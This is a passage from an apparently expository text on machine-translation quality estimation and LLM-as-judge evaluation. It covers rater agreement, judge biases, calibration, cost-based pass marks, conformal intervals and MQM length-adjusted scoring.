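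Most of the physicians' disagreement depends on the particular case. Differences between physicians, such as how lenient they are, account for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, whereas the translators who marked errors for Freitag and colleagues differed widely in strictness. Yes-or-no decisions probably leave less room for such differences. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording features that Borgohain and Mariathas measured, together with the length of the answer, explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

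Missing information had a clearer effect. When the question left out important context or was ambiguous, the odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times higher than for questions with no uncertainty. When the medical evidence was uncertain, the odds were no higher. A checker can reduce disagreement by writing clearer, more complete questions, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3% of the variation.

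Lawyers and LLM judges reach similar levels of agreement on criteria of this sort. In *LexRubric* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of items on average, with a κ of 0.59. In *JHealthBench-L*, two Japanese physicians agreed on 76% of items, with a κ of 0.51. BenGER's judge and reviewers agreed most on the dimensions with structured criteria and least on presentation and form. RAND, an American research institute, also found some direct evidence that rubrics help. Its grader with a single rubric had an error against expert scores 9 to 25 percentage points lower than its baseline graders did.

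Agreement on total scores can differ from agreement on single criteria. If one doctor marks criteria 1, 2 and 3 out of five as met and another marks 3, 4 and 5, both give the answer 60%, yet they agree on only one criterion. Totals can also differ by more than the agreement on single criteria would suggest. The two Japanese physicians' totals for an answer differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. A checker should therefore report agreement on both the single criteria and the totals.

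Which of two graders is stricter can also depend on the kind of criterion. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single question and stricter on the 34 general criteria. Subtracting a constant from one grader's scores can't correct for this, and scores from two graders are not comparable even if both use the same rubric.

A judge's score depends as much on how researchers count agreement among several experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which a judge agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, the same judge scored 83% when matching any one expert counted as agreement and 51% when it had to match the majority. On a yes-or-no question, a judge always matches at least one expert when the experts are split. If three doctors are unanimous on four answers and split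 on six, a judge that contradicts them on all four still scores 60% under the first rule.

### Length, order and the judge's own style

Agreement figures can hide biases in an LLM judge. The best known are preferences for longer answers, for the answer shown first and for text in the judge's own style.

*Length.* *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts review 50 cases because its judge might have favoured wordy judgments. The correlations with the experts, from 0.45 to 0.77, don't settle the matter. If longer judgments also tend to be better, a judge that mostly counts words will agree with the experts fairly well. A partial correlation removes the part that length explains. With j for the judge, e for the experts and l for length,

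r(je without l) = (r_je − r_jl × r_el) / √((1 − r_jl²)(1 − r_el²))

Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with the experts' scores and 0.60 with length, while the experts' scores correlate at 0.40 with length. Controlling for length lowers the correlation between judge and experts to 0.35. The judge's scores also correlate more strongly with length than the experts' do. This difference is the real sign of distortion, since the experts may have good reasons to prefer fuller answers.

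Narayanan checked whether summary length could explain why the Qwen2.5 judge separated the 16 systems so well, since the judge's scores varied with length and the systems wrote summaries of very different lengths. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 39.5% of the variation in the judge's scores, and still accounted for 36.9% after the effect of length was removed. A more direct test of whether a judge gives higher scores to longer answers is to add a paragraph of repetition to some good answers and check that their scores don't rise.

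A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first. Showing it every pair in both orders can reveal this. Suppose the judge chooses the same answer in both orders for 70 of 100 pairs, whichever answer comes first for 25, and whichever comes second for 5. Ordinary inconsistency would split the 30 changed verdicts about evenly, so a split of 25 to 5 suggests a strong preference for the first answer. The simplest remedy is to count a changed verdict as a tie. Showing each pair once in random order, as the experts saw the research reports, stops this preference from favouring one system, but 30 of the 100 verdicts would still depend on chance.

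Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem, and *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) chose a 5-point scale for this reason. However, this produces many ties. Narayanan avoided them by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so that a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 make 4.4. This also gives the same result every time, whereas a judge that writes out its score may change it from one run to the next.

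*The judge's own style.* GDPval's grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts about documents from the stronger OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Part of the drop occurred because documents from strong models are harder to distinguish from a professional's, so the experts also agreed less with each other about them. But difficulty alone would not explain why the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on models from other companies. Style may also have influenced the experts, since OpenAI's models often used dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

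To find which way a judge is biased, a checker should subtract the experts' scores from the judge's, because a drop in agreement doesn't show the direction. If the judge scores other companies' answers 3 points too high and answers from its own developer's models 8 points too high, it favours its own family by 5 points. Without expert scores, a cheaper test is to add a second judge from another developer. *JHealthBench-L* adds one whenever its grader and a model under test come from the same developer, and reports the model's rank under both graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version of GDPval in which a panel of judges compares the documents. A panel reduces the effect of one model's preference for its own style, but it won't remove a preference that all the judges share.

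## Turning a score into an accept or reject decision

An agency whose program scores segments from 0 to 100 must decide what score a segment needs to go to the client unread. Neither agreement figures nor the program's scale determines this pass mark, so the agency has to find it by comparing scores with experts' decisions on a sample. The example below uses 1,000 invented segments.

### From scores to probabilities

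Experts first label each segment acceptable or unacceptable. The question they answer should match the decision the agency will make, because "Is this free of errors?" is far stricter than "Would you deliver this unchanged?" In their *ROC Analysis* paper, Garland and Berger report that even the winning Chinese-to-English system in WMT's 2023 contest had errors in 799 of 1,177 segments by their count. A program that correctly accepted only error-free segments would reject about two thirds of that system's output. Since experts disagree, three people should label each segment, and the majority should decide.

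Garland and Berger want the sample to match the work the program will judge in language pair, domain, type of content and translator, whether human or machine. They suggest at least about 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable segments. If one segment in ten is unacceptable, finding 50 of them means labelling about 500 segments.

The next step is to sort the segments into score bands and count how many the experts accepted in each.

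| Score | Segments | Acceptable | Share acceptable | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 25% |
| 50–59 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| 60–69 | 70 | 50 | 71% | 71% |
| 70–79 | 200 | 192 | 96% | 95.4% |
| 80–89 | 300 | 285 | 95% | 95.4% |
| 90–100 | 340 | 333 | 98% | 98% |

A reliability diagram plots the share of acceptable texts in each score band against the score. If a score of 75 meant a 75% chance that an expert would accept the text, the points would lie on the diagonal. Here the experts accepted 96% of the segments that scored in the 70s, so the point for that band lies well above the diagonal. The scores understate the chance of acceptance, which does no harm once the agency knows it.

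Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of texts in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share acceptable in band b − average predicted probability in band b|

Suppose the average scores in the six bands are 40, 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95. Read as percentages, they give an ECE of 0.095, which means the scores differ from the true acceptance rate by 9.5 percentage points on average. A program with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. If a program gave every segment a 90, its ECE here would be 0, because the experts accepted exactly 90% of the sample, but its scores would not separate good segments from bad ones.

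Isotonic regression turns the scores into probabilities of acceptance. It fits the curve f that minimises Σ(y − f(s))², where s is the score and y is the expert's decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject), on the condition that f never falls as s rises. The usual procedure works upwards from the lowest score. When a band has a lower acceptance rate than the one before it, the procedure merges the two and uses their combined rate. Here the 80s had a slightly lower acceptance rate than the 70s, so the two bands merge, with 477 acceptable segments out of 500, or 95.4%. In practice the software starts from individual scores and finds the bands itself.

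The method assumes only that texts with higher scores are, on average, no worse than texts with lower scores. With few labels, it fits chance variation too closely, so a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters is safer. The 71% in the third band is based on 70 segments, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 60% to 81%.

### Choosing the pass mark from the costs

The program can make two mistakes. It can accept a bad segment, which may mislead a reader or lose a client, or it can flag a good one, which wastes a translator's time. Let M be the cost of a missed bad segment, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability from the curve that a text is acceptable. Accepting the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M and flagging it has an expected cost of p × F, so accepting is cheaper when

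p > M / (M + F)

If a missed bad segment costs ten times as much as a false alarm, p must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. Only segments scoring 70 or more qualify. Counting the costs in the sample gives the same answer:

| Pass mark | Bad accepted | Good flagged | Total cost if M = 2 | Total cost if M = 10 | Total cost if M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 40 | **140** | 540 | 1,540 |
| 70 | 30 | 90 | 150 | **390** | 990 |
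| 80 | 22 | 282 | 326 | 502 | 942 |
| 90 | 7 | 567 | 581 | 637 | **777** |

Harm is measured in units of one false alarm. The program and its scores are the same in every column, but the best pass mark is 60 for text that hardly matters and 90 for text where a mistake does serious harm. Garland and Berger call this kind of calculation an approximation, because one mistranslated dosage can do more harm than a hundred clumsy sentences. If errors differ that much, it makes sense to count the severe ones separately.

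Agencies that can't estimate what a mistake costs can choose a pass mark based on a budget or a quality target instead. An agency with the budget to check 16% of its segments would set the pass mark at 70 and deliver 30 bad segments in every 1,000. An agency that tolerates no more than 10 bad segments in 1,000 would need a pass mark of 90 and would have to check 66% of its segments. Both calculations assume that translators fix every bad segment they check. If they fix only 80%, the first agency delivers 44 bad segments in every 1,000 instead of 30.

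The choice of scoring program can also depend on the pass mark. Garland and Berger found that CometKiwi separated good from bad segments better overall than prismSrc, an older program, on the output of one Chinese-to-English system. CometKiwi was better at finding bad segments among the lowest scores, but prismSrc was better at picking out error-free ones among the highest. PrismSrc would therefore be the better choice for selecting a small set of clean translations as training data.

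The pass mark then needs testing on labelled texts that were not used to choose it, because the mark that performs best on one sample does so partly by chance. Similarly, the isotonic curve's ECE of about 0.002 was measured on the sample used to fit it, so it doesn't show how well the curve works on new texts. The result to report is the share of accepted segments in the held-out texts that are bad, with its uncertainty. Thirty bad segments out of 840 accepted is 3.6%, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 5.1%. Showing that fewer than 1% are bad would take about 300 accepted segments with no bad ones.

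### When the share of bad texts changes

At a pass mark of 70, the program in the example flags 70 of the 100 bad segments, or 70%, and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 good ones, or 10%. Suppose the agency takes on harder texts, or switches to a cheaper translation engine, and 300 segments in every 1,000 are now bad. Even if the program still catches 70% of the bad segments and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, the results change a great deal:

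| Bad segments per 1,000 | Flagged | Bad among flagged | Accepted | Bad among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 112 | 14 (12.5%) | 888 | 6 (0.7%) |
| 100 | 160 | 70 (43.8%) | 840 | 30 (3.6%) |
| 300 | 280 | 210 (75%) | 720 | 90 (12.5%) |

With 300 bad segments, one accepted segment in eight is bad, although the program tells good segments from bad exactly as well as before. Measures based only on the two rates, such as the area under the ROC curve, would show no change. In the first row, where the translation engine is very good, seven out of eight alarms are false, and the translators who check them may stop taking them seriously.

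The pass mark has to move because the probabilities behind it have moved. Among segments that scored between 70 and 89, the sample had 477 good ones to 23 bad, or 20.7 to 1. If the ratio of good to bad in the whole stream of work changes, these odds change in proportion:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of good to bad / old ratio of good to bad)

The overall ratio of good to bad segments has fallen from 9:1 to 7:3, so the new odds are about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. That is below the 91% that a cost ratio of ten requires, so the best pass mark rises from 70 to 90. The program then accepts only 280 segments, 21 of them bad. The total cost is 651, compared with 970 at the old pass mark and 700 for flagging everything, so the program saves little on this material.

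The formula works only if good texts and bad texts each have the same distribution of scores as before. Garland and Berger doubt that this often holds in translation, because an engine that makes more errors usually makes different ones, and a program may detect some kinds much better than others. Collecting new labels is safer. An agency can tell when it needs them by watching the share of segments that the program flags, which in this example would rise from 16% to 28%.

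A change of domain can do more damage than a change in the share of bad texts, because the score may also become worse at ranking texts. A pass mark set in penalty points has to account for text length.

### A pass mark for each translation direction

Human ratings already differ a great deal between language pairs. In *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a collection of rated translations for Indian languages, the worst 30% of segments are those rated below 79.2 for English to Hindi, but below 25.0 for Nepali to English. Using a cutoff of 50 for both pairs would therefore remove fewer than 30% of the Hindi segments and more than 30% of the Nepali ones.

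Automated scores add further differences. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to filter the huge collections of translated sentences that developers use for training. They tested nine quality estimation programs on professional translations from FLORES-200, a set of sentences available in 204 language varieties, which gives 41,412 translation directions when English to Wolof and Wolof to English count separately. The translations were good, so a well-calibrated program should score them near 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

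Even using the program that gave the highest average score in each translation direction, professional translations averaged below 0.5 in 7,562 directions (18.3%), so a universal pass mark of 0.5 would reject the typical professional translation there. ReMedy gave the highest average in 39.5% of directions, a small Qwen3 model in 29.0% and MetricX in 21.3%. Scores depended more on whether a program's developers listed the target language as supported than on whether they listed the source language. The Qwen3 model averaged 0.650 when its developers listed only the target language and 0.411 when they listed only the source.

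Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that each direction needs its own program and pass mark. They define both in formulas but give no values for the pass marks. Their rule is to choose the program that scores the professional translations highest, but a program that gave everything a 1 would then be chosen for every direction. They acknowledge that high scores for good translations don't guarantee low scores for bad ones, and their test set has no bad translations.

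Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, set a separate pass mark for each translation direction when they prepared data for a language model covering 34 European languages, having found that CometKiwi's scale varied drastically between language pairs. For each language pair, they calculated CometKiwi's average score on the professional translations in FLORES and set the pass mark 25% higher. If those translations average 0.60, a sentence pair needs 0.75. This is strict, but discarding usable sentences does little harm when millions remain. Taken literally, the rule fails for language pairs with high averages, since an average of 0.80 would put the pass mark at 1.00, the top of the scale.

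Rescaling the scores so that a single cut-off can serve every direction is another solution, and Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, used it for 19 African languages. They ran three trained metrics on about 352,000 human translations and found, for each metric and direction, the median score and the median distance from it (MAD). A new translation with score x then gets

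z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

and the average of the three z values decides whether it stays. (The sign flips for MetricX, where lower is better.) Suppose one direction has a median of 0.70 and a MAD of 0.05, and another has a median of 0.50 and a MAD of 0.10. A score of 0.60 becomes −1.35 in the first direction and +0.67 in the second, so the same raw score is poor in one and above average in the other.

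Gritta and colleagues then trained translation models on the data that passed various cut-offs. A model trained on a filtered set of 1.76 billion tokens did as well as one trained on the full 44.93 billion, scoring 0.530 against 0.528 on SSA-COMET, a metric built for African languages. They also tested having the program score each pair in the wrong direction, treating the translation as the source. The resulting models did 12.0% worse on MetricX and 3.1% worse on SSA-COMET, but no worse on chrF. The training data was selected using metrics related to MetricX and SSA-COMET, so those two may exaggerate the loss.

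Rescaling can't help when the score has no connection with quality. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) used LaBSE, a program that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, to score 24,999 machine-made sentence pairs for Kokborok, a language of northeast India. LaBSE's training data contained no Kokborok. A cut-off of 0.3 would have kept 44.6% of the pairs and one of 0.6 would have kept 10%, but a manual check found acceptable translations at every score, including those below 0.1. The reliability diagram would be a flat line, and any pass mark would throw away good sentences at random.

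A pass mark can also apply to a whole translation system. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) had four people rate translations from seven combinations of system and language, and counted an average of 3 as usable in an emergency. A straight line fitted to the seven averages gave the BLEU and chrF scores that correspond to a 3. The correlations were high, at 0.94 and 0.97, but with only seven points the 95% interval for the 0.94 runs from about 0.65 to 0.99. These pass marks are rough guides for choosing a system and are of little use for judging a single sentence.

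### Sending a fixed share to an expert

Where experts are very scarce, they need to know which translations to read first. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, studied this for Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Three LLMs (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3) each translated 15,493 passages into English, for a total of 46,479 translations. Metzger then tested several ways of ranking the translations by risk without a human reference translation.

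The best was a panel of three stronger LLMs, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each scored the translation from 0 to 100 with a GEMBA prompt, and the average score determined the order of review. To check the ranking, Metzger drew 3,000 translations, including the 500 that a cheaper preliminary score had marked as riskiest. The same three LLMs then labelled each translation as valid or as containing a minor or major error, this time with access to an existing English translation. A majority of the three found major errors in 207 translations.

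Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 translations himself. He chose mostly difficult cases for this set, such as those where the panel's scores and its labels conflicted, and found major errors in 91. The table shows what share of the major errors an expert would see by reading the riskiest translations first:

| Share reviewed | Major errors found, LLM labels (3,000) | Major errors found, author's labels (500) | Most that anyone could find in the 500 |
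|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.4% | 24.2% | 27% |
| 10% | 81.6% | 47.3% | 55% |
| 20% | 94.7% | 73.6% | 100% |

Most of the drop from 81.6% to 47.3% comes from the small number of translations reviewed. Ten per cent of 500 is 50 translations, which can include at most 50 of the 91 major errors, and the panel's top 50 contained 43. At 20% this limit no longer applies, but the panel still missed about a quarter of the errors. Some of these misses are due to the difficult sample and some to the LLM labels, which came from the same models as the scores and so probably reflect some of the same mistakes. Metzger's labels are the better evidence, though they come from one person.

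The results depend on having a judge that is stronger than the translator. When Metzger replaced the panel with models of the same class as the translators, none of which scored its own work, reviewing 10% of the output caught 61.4% of the major errors identified by the LLM labels, down from 81.6%. Anyone who already translates with the best available model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

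The share of flagged texts that are bad also depends on how common bad texts are overall. Of the translations in the panel's riskiest 10%, 56.3% had major errors, but the sample deliberately included many risky translations. Metzger estimates that only 2.9% of all 46,479 translations have major errors, so if reviewers checked 10% of them, at most 29% of those checked would have major errors.

Sending the expert a fixed share of translations keeps the workload predictable, but more errors go undetected when a batch is bad. Metzger also tried a pass mark, which flagged any translation that at least one judge scored 60 or lower. It flagged 4.5% of the larger sample and 22.2% of the difficult one, so a publisher with a single Pali scholar could not plan the scholar's workload.

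### Intervals around a score

So far every text with the same score has received the same treatment, with no allowance for how far the score may be from the expert's. Conformal prediction supplies that allowance. It puts an interval around each score that should contain the expert's score at a stated rate, such as 90%. The simplest version needs a calibration sample of n texts that both the program and an expert have scored:

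1. Calculate the gap between the program's score and the expert's for each text.
2. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
3. Add that gap to each new score, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

With 99 texts, the method uses the 90th smallest gap. If that gap is 14 points, a translation scored 85 gets an interval from 71 to 99. The theory guarantees that intervals made this way contain the expert's score at least 90% of the time on average, and at most 91% if no two gaps are equal. The guarantee holds even if the program is poor, but its intervals will be wide.

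With intervals, the agency can also send uncertain cases to a translator instead of accepting or rejecting them. If an expert score of 70 is good enough, it can accept the translation above, since even the low end of its interval passes. It can reject one scored 50, with an interval from 36 to 64, and send one scored 75 to a translator because its interval, from 61 to 89, includes both passing and failing scores. Leaving uncertain cases to ordinary users works less well. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people who saw feedback about a translation's quality made more accurate decisions about translations that were safe to share than about those that a bilingual person needed to check first.

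Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested the method on COMET, using human ratings from WMT's 2020 contest for 16 language pairs. Intervals from six existing ways of estimating COMET's uncertainty were meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time, but did so between 24% and 86% of the time. Adjusting them to minimise a version of ECE for intervals left coverage below 70%. After conformal prediction, coverage for all six was between 89.9% and 91.3%.

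The intervals were wide, averaging between 2.3 and 3.1 standard deviations of the human ratings, depending on the method. If the ratings followed a bell curve, someone who ignored the translations and always guessed the average would need an interval about 3.3 standard deviations wide. COMET's score therefore narrowed the range by less than a third, which leaves many segments in the band that a person has to check.

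The 90% is also an average over all texts. Zerva and Martins found that coverage varied from 79% to 99% across language pairs and methods, and was mostly too low for translation into English. Calculating a separate gap for each language pair brought coverage for every pair to between 88% and 92%. Coverage was harder to correct for bad translations. For those rated at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, one method's intervals contained the human rating less than half the time. Grouping the calibration texts by quality helped only partly, because a new text's group has to be estimated from the program's own score. An agency that uses these intervals to accept texts will therefore be wrong most often about bad translations.

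Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied conformal methods to LLM judges of summaries and reasoning. For GPT-4o mini on the SummEval news summaries, one method gave intervals with about 90% coverage that were 0.69 points wide for consistency but 2.62 for coherence, on a scale four points long. An interval as wide as the one for coherence rarely settles whether to accept or reject a text. On reasoning tasks, the same method's coverage was 84% to 86%, with calibration samples of only about 100 items. Zerva and Martins recommend about 1,000 calibration items.

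The midpoint of the interval can be a better score than the original. GPT-4o mini's fluency scores differed from the experts' by almost 2 points on average, while the midpoints differed by 0.49. The improvement comes largely from correcting the scale, which isotonic regression also does, so using the midpoints requires the same expert labels.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires new texts to resemble the calibration sample. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) describes the method as making no assumptions about how the data are distributed, but that is true only of the distribution's shape. The calibration and new texts must still be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. A new domain, a new translation engine or a change in the share of bad texts breaks this condition. Suppose the intervals cover 94.4% of good translations and 50% of bad ones. With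 10% bad translations, overall coverage is the promised 90%. With 30% bad translations, it falls to 81%, and the program's output would not show the drop.

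## Adjusting the pass mark to the length of the text

An agency that scores each segment separately can use one pass mark if the segments are about equally long. But many translation buyers check longer samples and count penalty points. Penalty totals grow with length, so the number of points allowed for a pass has to grow too, though practitioners disagree about how fast.

The standard rule scales the pass mark in proportion to length, so a buyer that accepts 5 penalty points in 1,000 words accepts 2.5 in 500 words and 10 in 2,000. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, quote a very large buyer that adopted a new scoring method in 2020 and asked its evaluators to report every case where the score didn't match their own impression. The scores were "overly harsh" on very short samples and "too lenient" on very long ones. The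 evaluators would fail a one-page translation for a single major mistranslation. They wanted to fail a seven-page translation after three or four such errors, but the proportional rule tolerated about seven.

### Three scoring models

The MQM Council, a volunteer group that develops the MQM scheme, has published three ways to turn penalty points into a score. The raw model subtracts the points per 100 words from 100:

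raw score = 100 − 100 × points / words

The score isn't really the error-free share of the text, as Lommel and colleagues describe it, because a major error counts for 5 penalty points whether it affects one word or ten. Most translations also score within a narrow band near the top. In their examples, a buyer of legal translations might allow 5 penalty points per 1,000 words, for a pass mark of 99.5, while a company that translates technical help written by its users might allow 28, for a pass mark of 97.2.

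The calibrated linear model stretches this band so that every buyer can use the same round pass mark:

points per 1,000 words = points × 1,000 / words

score = 100 − points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) / allowed points per 1,000 words

Suppose both buyers choose 90 as their pass mark and receive an 800-word text with 4 penalty points, or 5 per 1,000 words. The legal buyer's score is 100 − 5 × 10/5 = 90, which just passes. The other buyer's score is 100 − 5 × 10/28 = 98.2. The word "calibrated" can mislead, because the formula only converts the buyer's allowance to a convenient number. A score of 90 matches what experts would accept only if the buyer based the allowance on experts' decisions.

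Translation software already offers both linear models. On Smartling, a translation platform, customers set the number of acceptable points and the program then updates the raw and calibrated pass marks automatically, according to the help page *What is MQM*.

The non-linear model lets the allowance rise more slowly than the word count. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, developed it further and set out when to use each model. Their limits differ from those that the Council's members gave a year earlier, and the earlier paper's text and chart also differ from each other:

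| | Too short to score | Linear model | Non-linear model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lommel and colleagues, text | Under 250 words | About 300 to 5,000 | Above 5,000 |
| Lommel and colleagues, chart | Under 500 | 500 to 5,000 | Above 5,000 |
| Gladkoff and colleagues | Under 250 | 250 to 3,000 | Above 3,000 |

### Drawing a curve through two tolerances

In the non-linear model, the number of points allowed in a text of x words is

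E(x) = a ln(1 + bx)

where ln is the natural logarithm, a sets the overall level and b determines how soon the curve flattens. To find a and b, a buyer needs to say how many points it would tolerate at two lengths. Gladkoff and colleagues use a buyer that tolerates 5 points in 1,000 words and 2 in 250, where the proportional rule would allow only 1.25. Dividing one condition by the other removes a:

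ln(1 + 250b) / ln(1 + 1,000b) = 2/5 = 0.4

No rearrangement isolates b, but trial and error finds it quickly. The left side is 0.32 for b = 0.001 and 0.52 for b = 0.01, so b lies between them, and b = 0.00288 gives 0.400. Then a = 5 / ln(3.88) = 3.688. The two rules allow these points:

| Words | Proportional rule | Curve | Curve, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
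| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 12.5 | 1.3 |

A 3,000-word text with 9 points fails under the curve but passes comfortably under the proportional rule. The Council's default scheme includes a "critical" error level worth 25 points. The proportional rule allows exactly 25 points in 5,000 words, so a text of that length would pass if its only error were critical. Under the curve, a text would have to be about 300,000 words long to pass with a critical error. Many buyers avoid this problem by failing any text that contains a critical error, whatever its length.

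With a reference length of 1,000 words, the proportional allowance stays within 20% of the curve for texts of 579 to 1,460 words. With a reference length of 2,000 words, the range is 1,307 to 2,747. Gladkoff and colleagues recommend the curve whenever the sample size differs from the reference length by more than about 20%, and treat this as the same as a 20% gap between the allowance and the curve. The two conditions differ, because 20% either side of 1,000 words is 800 to 1,200. Their curve is also inconsistent with the upper limit of 3,000 words for the linear model, since with a 1,000-word reference length the proportional rule allows 42% more points than the curve at 2,000 words. If the curve is right, a text's distance from the reference length matters more than which length range it falls into.

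The result depends heavily on the buyer's two answers. Gladkoff and colleagues kept the tolerance of 2 points at 250 words and varied the other one:

| Tolerance at 1,000 words | Allowed at 2,000 words | Allowed at 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 11.6 |

Allowing one more or one fewer minor error at 1,000 words changes the allowance at 3,000 words by about 3 points, so they recommend asking about more than two lengths and fitting the curve to all the answers. The allowance also depends on the formula. A power curve, in which the allowance grows as the word count raised to a fixed power, passes through the same two tolerances if the power is 0.66, but it allows 10.3 points at 3,000 words instead of 8.4.

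### Evidence for the curve

Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three large institutions that buy or produce translations how many minor errors would feel acceptable in samples of 1 to 20 pages, at 250 words a page. They told the managers to rely on intuition, without calculating. The questionnaire showed the lengths in random order, hid earlier answers and repeated two lengths at the end to check for consistency. At all three institutions, the number of acceptable errors rose with length but flattened for longer texts.

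The paper prints seven answers from the first institution:

| Pages | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable minor errors | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The logarithmic curve fits these answers with an R² of 0.945, meaning that it accounts for 94.5% of the variation in them. A straight line forced through zero, as the proportional rule requires, has an R² of only 0.044. A line that is free to start anywhere begins at 2.8 errors for zero pages, rises by 0.31 per page and has an R² of 0.78. Gladkoff and colleagues list such a line in their comparison but leave its row blank. The curve still fits better, with about a quarter of that line's squared error, so the answers do flatten as texts get longer. However, the gap between 0.945 and 0.044 greatly exaggerates how much better a curve fits than a straight line in general.

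The institution's first four answers allow exactly one error per page, so its tolerance was proportional between 500 and 1,250 words. Nothing in its answers suggests that the proportional rule is too harsh on short texts. The two-point method can't produce a curve from the answers at two and four pages, because it works only if the allowance rises more slowly than the length. The institution's answers support a proportional allowance for up to five pages and a much slower rise after that.

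The method may also have produced some of the flattening. Gladkoff and colleagues motivate the curve with the Weber–Fechner law, a nineteenth-century psychological finding that a sensation grows with the logarithm of its cause, so each additional error would bother a reader less than the one before. They present this as an analogy and don't claim the law literally applies to translation errors. But if people's sense of quantity is compressed in this way, it should also affect their questionnaire answers. A manager guessing, without calculating, how many errors are acceptable in 20 pages may name too small a number, and might accept more in a real 20-page translation.

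Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their study read translations of different lengths and accepted or rejected them without knowing the error count. They also acknowledge that they have not yet measured whether the curve makes evaluators agree more, although their abstract lists better agreement among its benefits. Two of the three work for translation companies, and they developed the model with the groups that are writing it into the MQM standard, so an independent test would be more informative than a fourth survey of their own.

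The paper reports one real decision, in which expert reviewers rejected a 5,000-word English-to-German marketing translation that had passed under the proportional rule. It contained 23 minor errors, and the curve allowed 16. The paper credits the case to Lommel and colleagues, but their text doesn't mention it. The rejection is consistent with the curve, but also with a proportional rule that allows 4.5 errors per 1,000 words instead of 5.

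The best evidence comes from *Rethinking LQE Metrics*, in which Pantcheva analysed a little over 8,000 real reviews in more than 30 languages, all from one project at the translation company RWS, where she works. The reviewers had marked errors and also rated their overall impression from 1 to 100. An impression of 80 corresponded to 15 penalty points per 1,000 words in samples under 500 words, but to 8 in samples of 2,000 to 4,000 words. At 15 points per 1,000 words, the largest samples got a rating of about 68.

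Reviewers in this project therefore tolerated nearly twice the error rate in short samples, in line with the complaint about the proportional rule. This result needs some caution because 84% of the reviews were of samples of around 1,000 words, so the figures for short and long samples come from far fewer reviews. Reviewers in some cultures also gave high ratings whatever they found, because open criticism is impolite there. Chance has a larger effect in short samples, where one minor error more or less changes the rate by several points per 1,000 words. This random variation flattens the fitted line between errors and impressions, and could make reviewers of short samples look more tolerant than they are.

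Pantcheva's own theory predicts a curve that bends much less. It is based on the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, which holds that children learn a grammatical rule covering N cases as long as it has no more than N / ln N exceptions. That is 22 exceptions for 100 verbs and 145 for 1,000. If translation errors worked the same way, a buyer who allowed 5 points in 1,000 words would allow 12.9 in 3,000, which is closer to the proportional rule's 15 than to the logarithmic curve's 8.4. The buyer would allow only 20.3 points in 5,000 words, so the marketing translation would fail under this rule too.

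In the reviews, the tolerated error rate was 1.9 times as high in short samples as in long ones, which is between the two theories' predictions. For 300 words compared with 3,000, the Tolerance Principle predicts a ratio of 1.4, and the curve with a = 3.688 and b = 0.00288 predicts 2.75. The reviews support a tolerated error rate that falls as texts get longer, but not any particular formula.

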